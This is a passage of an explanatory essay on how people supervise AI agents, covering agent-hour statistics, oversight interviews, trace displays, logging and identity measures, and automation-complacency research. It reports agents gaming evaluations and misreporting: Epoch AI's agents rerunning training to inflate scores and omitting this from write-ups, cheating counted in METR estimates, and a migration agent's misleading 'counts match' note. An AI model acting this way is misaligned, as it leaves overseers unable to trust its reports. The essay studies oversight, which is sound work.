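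Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks succeeded. If its judgements were right, people intervened less because the agent needed less help.

The approval figures describe a default that Anthropic has since replaced. In August 2026, it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check would review actions in place of the user on most of its paid plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent looks for another approach. New users on those plans therefore start without the step-by-step approval requests that most sessions still included in February, so a high rate of automatic approval no longer shows that users have learned to trust the agent. The code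 editor Cursor has a similar automated review, and the company reports that only about 7% of chats using it interrupt the user at all.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

In the October study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examined their own company's staff, who probably use agents more than anyone else. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, the study combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, calendars and hiring scorecards with 17 long interviews.

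Their best-known result is that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to the method quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers added up the running time of sessions that employees directed, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and divided by total employee hours, assuming a 40-hour week. A ratio of six to one therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week, equivalent to six sessions running at once for a whole working week.

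Some of those hours may have been idle, because the method excludes only the long waits. This implies that an agent waiting 20 minutes for an answer still counts as working. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The date when agents overtook people also depends on what one counts. 华尔街见闻 gives March 2026 for a total that includes agents running without anyone directing them, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relying on a Guardian article, gives May.

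Agent hours measure activity rather than output. An agent that searches the wrong folder all night adds as many hours as one that spends the night completing a useful job. To measure output, the researchers counted code commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, among other things. Commits per engineer had risen to five times the rate of six months earlier. Sales staff also closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. This is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones because it rules out lasting differences between people as an explanation. But an employee may take up a tool just when a suitable project arrives, and the researchers caution that adoption "is not random" and that more code is not necessarily better code.

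Another Anthropic figure, from a June 2026 report, is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems in May. This measures Claude's output but not how closely people supervised it. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* explains that a widely shared post misreported the figure as 80% of the company's engineers having "moved to agents".

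### The growth of meta-work

Meta-work, the effort that goes into managing agents instead of the task itself, is the closest measure of how much Anthropic's employees were supervising. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that meta-work's share of the average employee's interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. Examples in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) include writing specifications for runs with many agents, giving agents performance reviews, having one agent check another's output, and building an agent to sort requests from other agents.

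The 22% figure for managing agents is a share of sessions, though some press accounts reported it as a share of employees' working time. It probably also misses a good deal of supervision. A lawyer who asks an agent to compare two contracts and then checks the answer is supervising it, but her session is about contracts. A staff survey in April gives a rough cross-check. It asked employees how AI had changed their daily work, and 20% of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes. Because the question was open, other employees may have had the same experience but mentioned something else.

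Fortin, who writes for a company that sells software for approving agents' requests, also reports that written standing instructions for agents at Anthropic grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Writing these instructions is what Sheridan calls teaching, but no single supervisor could keep 8,500 of them in mind.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They took the average length of the output, converted it to words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups:

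| Group | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimate amounts to more than six million words a week for each engineer or researcher. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours, at 250 words a minute, would get through less than a tenth of that, and that speed is too fast for reading code carefully. Most of what these agents write therefore goes unread. Nobody has to read all of it, just as a manager does not read every draft that staff discard. The engineer in the migration could still look through the trace when the record counts disagreed, but with six agents running all week, she would need some other way of deciding where to look.

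The 80% waiting time does not show that the company needs more supervisors, though it seems to confirm Wilmers and colleagues' claim that human attention is the bottleneck. An agent may wait because its supervisor is busy with five others or at lunch, and an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. Hochstein observes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

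### One engineer and half a million lines

One person can move further toward supervising software than averages suggest. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

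The Bun port covered nearly 49,000 lines of the original a day. Reading that much would take ten hours a day at about 80 lines a minute, so the engineer can't have checked the work line by line. But the port, like the copied Cobol compiler, could be checked against an original, which makes it weaker evidence of how much new software one person can direct. It is also not independent of the other evidence, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

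### Different work, and perhaps no less of it

Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, interprets the October study using cognitive systems engineering, a field that developed in the early 1980s as computers took over the control of dangerous equipment. According to Hochstein, the field's central idea is that new automation changes the nature of people's work rather than simply reducing it, and some of the resulting work is entirely new.

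Many of the study's findings are consistent with agents creating new work for people. Employees now build tools for watching agents, a job that did not exist before agents. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains part of that, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. One engineer compared the agents' requests to those of small children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. Engineers now have to decide which requests matter, which is also work that the agents created. According to Hochstein, an agent can't judge when an interruption is worth it because it has no good model of what the engineer is doing at the moment.

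Some work did disappear. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. The team began using AI for them in the spring and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. The February study also found that interventions per session had fallen. Both observations are compatible with Hochstein's view if people use the saved time to run more sessions, as Anthropic's staff evidently did. The October study cannot show whether their total work rose or fell, because its comparison of hours assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week.

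The new work also requires different people. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires after early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Those percentages come from a company that tripled in size within a year and still hires more technical people than before. In the April survey, around a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge of a particular field. Hochstein worries about where later supervisors will come from, since senior engineers start out as junior ones.

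### How general is the shift?

Anthropic's staff work for the company that makes the agents, pay nothing for them, and feel what one of them called an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the October study, and that the company could list on the stock market as early as November. The suspicion is reasonable, because a report that employees cannot keep up with their agents seems to admit a problem but is also good publicity for the agents. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it does make Anthropic a poor stand-in for an ordinary employer.

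In the February data, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls by other companies' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. These figures exaggerate software's share of the jobs that people hand over, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times for one job, and each edit counts as a tool call. The Decoder therefore went too far in concluding that agents barely exist in other fields. However, the evidence on approvals and interruptions comes almost entirely from programming.

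Other measures suggest a gradual spread. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a study by two of the October study's researchers, which found that people in most sectors used AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could feasibly do. The study measured only the use of Claude, so it left out other companies' models. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic also notes that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than doubled since late 2025. This suggests wide adoption among programmers but shows little about how they supervise.

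Figures on chatbot use can be mistaken for evidence of supervision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* bases its headline on the finding that 52% of Claude conversations in November 2025 were "augmentation", Anthropic's term for conversations in which a person learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback. Someone who asks Claude to explain a tax form and then asks a follow-up question is not overseeing an agent. The figure is better evidence that about half of these conversations involved little delegation.

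Surveys of companies have a different weakness because they may not show how many employees work with agents. Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders for *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025). In the resulting report, *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of companies used agents for work with several stages, and 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or departments. A company can be in the 57% even if only one department has one such agent.

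The November study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), reached furthest beyond software. It drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies were all in the United States and included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, publishers and trucking companies, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). They reported few layoffs but less hiring, and often found AI most valuable where they had reorganised jobs and workplaces around it. This suggests that roles are changing outside software too. Because every company was already a customer and the researchers chose them for variety, the interviews can show what kinds of change occur but not how common they are.

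Programmers may have moved to supervising first because they can test an agent's code before anyone depends on it. Anthropic acknowledges in the February study that supervision may spread more slowly, or take another form, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. For example, a lawyer has to read a contract to know whether an agent's summary left out an important clause.

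## What do supervisors do, and what do they need to see?

Counts of approvals and interruptions show how often people step in, but they reveal little about the rest of their work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about that work for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because developers elsewhere were hesitant to take part due to worries about confidentiality agreements. The researchers wanted heavy users, and expected less experienced people to have the same difficulties more severely.

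### Four kinds of oversight work

Developers did some of the work before the agent had a task. They changed its settings, listed things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. One called the instruction file the most important asset and revised it constantly, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One could not choose the model because another team had set up the agent.

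Developers then planned the task with the agent. They asked for a draft plan, questioned it and corrected it before the agent changed any code. They split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves to show what they wanted. They found it hard to know how much to spell out. One developer imagined asking for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may add only the stop, but a good programmer would see that the program also needs a setting for how long the break lasts.

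The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The supervisors spoke most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, whereas another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Review was slow because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. They also had to repeat the full review after each correction because the agent might have changed something else.

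This division into four partly reflects the interviews, in which the researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run. They call it a useful way to organise the answers rather than an exact picture. The lack of monitoring is less likely to result from how the interviews were structured, because the researchers asked about it directly. But that finding may not hold for longer tasks. On company software, the developers usually delegated jobs that took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to watch. An agent that runs for 45 minutes can do much more damage before anyone reviews its work, although few people could keep their attention on it for that long.

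### Four shortcuts and how they fail

The developers had more output than they could read, so they took shortcuts in their reviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but each shortcut depends on an assumption that is sometimes false.

Several developers checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One said he didn't care what the agent did in between. Checking only the plan fails when the agent departs from it or fills a gap in it. The migration engineer's plan did not mention merging records, so rereading it would not have shown her that 700 customers had disappeared.

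Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that people could ignore the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, although a person would then have to take full responsibility for the tests. Passing tests are misleading when they omit the case that matters, or when an agent writes both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding.

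An agent may also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers its estimates for this model very uncertain, but the gap shows how much someone who looked only at passes could overrate an agent.

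Developers coped with too much information mainly by skimming lists of functions, summaries of changes and diagrams they had asked the agent to draw. Skimming can expose an unnecessary function or a missing file, but it is a poor way to find something rare. If the migration engineer had checked fifty customers picked at random from the first 100,000, she would have had only about a 30% chance of picking any of the 700.

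In unfamiliar territory, developers tended to trust the agent because they had little choice. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked "legit". Judging code by how it looks fails when the supervisor can't recognise a mistake. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement means less if they tend to make the same mistakes, and agents from different companies often use the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of the 30 prominent agents it examined relied on three families of models.

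### Do better traces help people find errors?

If traces were easier to read, supervisors might read them instead of taking some of these shortcuts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, each action with a short explanation, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

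In the first study, people used the agent as it was. They asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium. Six times the agent could not find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

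The researchers then tried three ways of condensing a trace, and asked people whether a finished answer was correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to the evidence. The third was a specification, which listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family did not want guest passes. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification. The ranking is tentative because each design came with different tasks, but it fits the reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing whether each step worked.

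For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
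| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. Both came from people accepting right answers, which two participants had rejected with the original display. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, they caught them somewhat faster and felt surer about the ones they missed.

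The study had only twelve participants, too few for firm conclusions. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the effect on confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Some said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

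A larger study would not remove one weakness of the new display. The researchers wrote its checklists by hand from the agent's trace, so when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist did too. The clearer layout can't correct these errors, so someone who relies on it will reach the wrong conclusion sooner.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

Most people read the agent's closing message instead of the trace. The model that did the work also writes this message, and it leaves out most of what happened. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows how misleading such a report can be even when few of its sentences are false.

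The research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better method of training language models. One ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with a recent one that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and counted only the part that fell within the task.

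Both agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, some of which scored higher by chance, so picking the best runs could exaggerate progress. Both models' reasoning in the transcripts shows they recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out.

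Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. That makes them harder to check, because a supervisor could verify every sentence and still not learn about the reruns. The migration agent's note "counts match after removing duplicates" had the same defect, since it was true once the reader accepted what the agent had counted as a duplicate.

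Newer models still seem to have the problem. When Epoch AI gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, the model had apparently learned the human method from its training data, and it based its own method on that one without crediting it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a December 2026 assessment of 135 papers that AI agents had produced. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of them, and their work showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

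All of this evidence comes from difficult research, where agents had many failures to leave out. An agent that copies a few files may well report accurately. But a supervisor depends on the report most when something has gone wrong, and that report is written by the same model that made the mistake. If the model used the wrong definition of a duplicate, its report will probably use it too.

The trace is better evidence than the report, though some parts of it are more reliable than others. The model writes the stated reasoning, which can be as mistaken as the report. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about a tenth of the time, and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. The harness records each command and its output, regardless of what the model later writes about them. But even this record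 doesn't show what happened inside the other system. In the pizza order, the shop's cart was better evidence than anything in the agent's log.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

To monitor an agent properly, a supervisor therefore needs a trace of its steps and a separate view of what changed in the outside system. She also needs to know which agent made each change and what it had permission to do. Since she cannot watch all of this continuously, she needs alerts that depend on the consequences of an action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out three measures that together cover most of these needs. The measures were intended mainly for regulators and the companies that run agents, but a firm can apply them to its own agents.

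An agent identifier marks an output as the work of an agent, and may identify which agent produced it. It can be as simple as an extra line at the top of a request to a website or database. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an agent card, which could list the underlying model, the agent's goal, tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. The designers must decide which outputs need the identifier and who may see it. For example, a bank might require one on every payment and show it to the recipient.

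In the migration, the agent's separate database account serves as its identifier. If the agent had used the engineer's account, the database log would list the agent's 700 merges as hers, along with her own correction of a misspelt name. Identification becomes harder when an agent starts other agents to do part of the work. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had done this.

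Activity logs record what goes into an agent and what comes out. The company that runs the agent can keep a log, which lets an investigator see how a tool's response affected the agent's later steps. The provider of each tool or service that the agent uses can also keep one, which shows what the agent did to the service. A log can hold every action or only the important ones. Some harm appears long after an agent has finished, so Chan and colleagues think that some logs may have to be kept long after the agents are gone.

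The real-time monitoring they propose is an automated check that flags or blocks an action as it happens. It does not require storing the activity, which matters to businesses with confidential data. Because the check must return a result immediately, it suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a forbidden tool. It would probably have allowed the 700 merges, since no rule forbade them.

Chan and colleagues also want the check to flag actions with large effects, even if they break no rule. Their examples include payments above a set amount, heavy use of computing power and the creation of many sub-agents. The company running the agent could then pause the action until it had confirmed the user's approval, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. These alerts depend on an action's effects rather than on how busy the agent is, so a single command to delete a table should trigger one immediately,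 even though counting records ten thousand times may not.

The obvious risk is to privacy. If an agent handles someone's post, shopping and appointments, its log is close to a record of that person's life, and governments or companies could abuse it. Chan and colleagues recommend collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving each investigator only the detail they need. They presented all three measures as options for further study. For the migration, a full log of every record would create another copy of 200,000 customers' details for the firm to protect. Logging only customer numbers and the time of each change would be enough to trace most losses.

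### What companies have built since 2024

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software agents could be easier to follow than human ones, because developers can design them to record their activities automatically, but that visibility remains limited. An index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues supports this. By the end of 2025, 10 of the agents showed detailed traces with visible reasoning, and another 6 showed summarised reasoning without the details of each tool call. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

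Fewer agents had a way for websites to identify them. Seven had published, stable details that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations, and only four companies sent substantive comments, so some agents may have undocumented features, though these would be of little use to supervisors who had no way of finding out about them.

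Researchers have meanwhile worked out in more detail what an identity should contain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two things an identifier might carry: a link to a legally recognised person or organisation, which need not be public, and a certificate about how the agent behaves. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that checks the operator's identity biometrically and proves cryptographically that the agent is running the expected code. These checks would expose an impostor or a swapped program but not a bad merge, because the right agent can run the right code and still make a mistake.

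*AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard yet covers a delegation from start to finish. This gap causes the most difficulty between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a log identifies an agent only if someone can reliably tie each entry to the agent that produced it. On the open internet, an agent can cause trouble under one identity and return under another, and people who run their own agents have nobody to issue credentials.

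A single firm has a much easier task, because it issues the accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only a stated purpose, expire, and cannot be transferred between agents. It also advises firms to repeat their checks when the underlying model changes. The migration engineer could follow most of this advice in a few minutes by creating an account for this one job that expires at the end of the week.

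### Finding a silent loss of data

Suppose the engineer has emptied the new database, added her rule against merging and restarted the agent. It now sends the 200,000 records in 200 batches of 1,000. The connection fails during batch 83, and the new database stores none of that batch. The agent tries to recover but loses track of which batch to send, so it sends batch 84 twice and never resends batch 83. The new database accepts repeated customer numbers, so it ends up with 200,000 rows, as many as the old one, but a thousand customers are missing and another thousand appear twice.

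The engineer could consult several records, and half of them would reassure her:

| Record | What she would find | Whether it reveals the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | "All 200,000 records copied, counts match" | No |
| A count of rows in each database | 200,000 in both | No |
| Fifty customers picked from the new database | All fifty match the old database | No, because she cannot pick a customer who is not there |
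| The trace | A connection error at batch 83, followed by two commands for batch 84 | Yes, if she reads those lines |
| The new database's own log | No entry for batch 83 and two for batch 84, all from the agent's account | Yes, and it shows which account made the changes |
| A list of customer numbers found only in the old database | 1,000 numbers | Yes, and it identifies every missing customer |

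The list of customer numbers is the best of these. It compares the two databases directly, takes one short query, and does not depend on anything the agent wrote. The engineer should run the query herself or have a fixed script run it, because an agent that has lost track of a batch may also misreport the comparison. The list shows only whether each customer arrived. A customer whose date changed from 3 April to 4 March would not appear on it, so the engineer still has to compare the contents of the records.

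She could also learn of the loss much earlier. After each batch, a script can count the different customer numbers in the new database and alert her if the total has not risen by 1,000. The alert would come at batch 83, with 117 batches still to go, without her having to watch the first 82. An alert for every error message would also have caught the failure, but agents meet errors constantly and recover from most of them, so she would soon have had dozens of needless alerts.

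The engineer should make these comparisons before the website switches over, because afterwards a difference between the two databases will no longer prove that anything was lost.

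## Why do people miss errors in automation that usually works?

An engineer who has watched 82 batches of customer records arrive intact has good reason to expect the same of the next one. If she stops checking and assumes each batch has arrived, she will nearly always be right, and the habit will harm the firm only when a batch goes missing. Pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers have faced the same problem for decades, and the psychologists who studied them have named its parts.

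Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been working well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A complacent engineer never opens the new database, while an engineer with automation bias opens it, sees that a date differs from the one on the customer's signed contract, and decides the contract must be wrong. Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will probably happen next. People who only watch a process tend to lose this awareness, along with the skills they no longer practise. When they have to take over, they respond more slowly and less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

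### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating a job can leave the person with a harder one. The paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument is that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Most of this work is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

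Bainbridge cites experiments published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed, and somebody has to notice if it stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so even an alert operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

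Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade with disuse. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging back and forth. An operator who has spent years watching may have a beginner's skill again, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, which take more skill than routine operation.

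The most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would not have those skills. Hochstein has much the same concern about where later supervisors will come from.

Kaber and Endsley describe two aircraft accidents in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* in which crews missed a problem while relying on automation. In one, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer do so. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. In the other, an airliner crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of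 the people on board. The crew had not set the wings correctly for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on failed to sound.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies address these cases. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and they should report unusual corrections instead of quietly compensating. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers won't accept that, practise on a simulator. When a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. That last remedy would make agents that write millions of words a week for each engineer much less efficient.

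Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to agents in general better than others. Bainbridge thought manual takeover was hardest when operators cannot simply stop the process, as with an aircraft in flight. The migration engineer can stop her agent and think for an hour with the old database intact, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. The half-hour limit also doesn't carry over directly, because a trace is full of events and only the errors are rare. The points about checking a faster decision-maker and losing unused skills apply almost unchanged. After two years of delegating date conversions, the engineer may no longer recognise a faulty one.

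### What the experiments found

Ten years later, two experiments measured complacency directly. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people with the alternating one.

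The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so consistent performance may make people less watchful even when it is bad. The other tasks mattered too, since people who had nothing to do except monitor caught failures very efficiently however well the routine performed. That result is encouraging for a supervisor who gives one agent her full attention for half an hour, but less so for the many developers who start an agent and turn to other work.

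In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when people must take over from automation. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions in a specialised field. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening, took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively taking in the program's recommendation.

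Leaving people part of the work may help them notice the automation's errors, and Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing it. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The work consisted of monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times and the student had to run everything manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked what was happening and what would happen next.

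Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and the computer carried out the plan. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people recovered worse from automation failures when the computer had been carrying out the plan for them. But automating the selection of options went with higher situation awareness and lower workload, the opposite of what a simple out-of-the-loop account predicts. Students also did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

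Experiments like these are small and their results sometimes conflict, so a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much they automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A score of +1 means that every increase in automation came with a better result, and −1 means a worse result each time. Routine performance scored +0.51. Performance after the automation failed completely, which nine experiments measured, scored −0.34, and situation awareness scored −0.29. More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance but reduce situation awareness and worsen performance after a failure.

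The pattern was much stronger where experiments compared automation that analysed information with automation that also chose the action. In those six experiments, routine performance scored +0.68 and performance after a breakdown scored −0.90, though the second figure is based on very little data because only two of the six measured recovery. The migration agent made the same shift from analysis to choosing the action when it went from listing 700 possible duplicates to selecting all of them for merging.

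### Do levels of automation predict performance in real work?

David Kaber later became a sympathetic critic of research on levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that Kaber admitted the results conflicted but wanted finer levels. He considered the levels useful to designers and did not want to abandon them before there was a replacement.

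Jamieson and Skraaning were more willing to abandon models of how automation affects operators. They had run experiments in realistic simulators of process plants for many years, and such models had predicted little there. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and only two tested professionals on their own kind of work. More automation made no significant difference to air traffic controllers on any of the six measures, but it improved airline pilots' routine performance. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, more automation improved situation awareness and left routine performance and workload unchanged.

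Practitioners have also had trouble using the levels. Several airlines dropped policies that defined fixed levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that can't be ranked in a simple order. At a 2014 meeting on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings reviewing the levels asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

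Wickens, who had helped devise the four-stage model, defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that the trade-off between better routine performance and worse recovery could address some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified the model in some ways and elaborated it in others.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody can predict from the level of automation alone how many failures a professional will miss. But their evidence does not show that the trade-off disappears with expertise. Of the five experiments they list with participants other than students, only the one with controllers measured how people recovered from a breakdown. The meta-analysis also counted every statistically insignificant difference as a tie, so an experiment too small to detect an effect scored zero. The laboratory work suggests that people will recover less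 well when an agent makes the decisions, but only a firm's own records can show how much less well its staff recover.

### Fewer errors and fewer catches

A more reliable system may still be safer even if people become worse at catching its errors. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and one person reviews them all. At first, 1 action in 200 is wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. A newer version gets only 1 in 2,000 wrong, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches 20%. Missed errors fall from an average of 0.8 a day to 0.16. The catch rates are invented, but research on complacency suggests that they would decline as errors become rarer.

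| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 2 | 0.2 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 1.2 | 0.04 |
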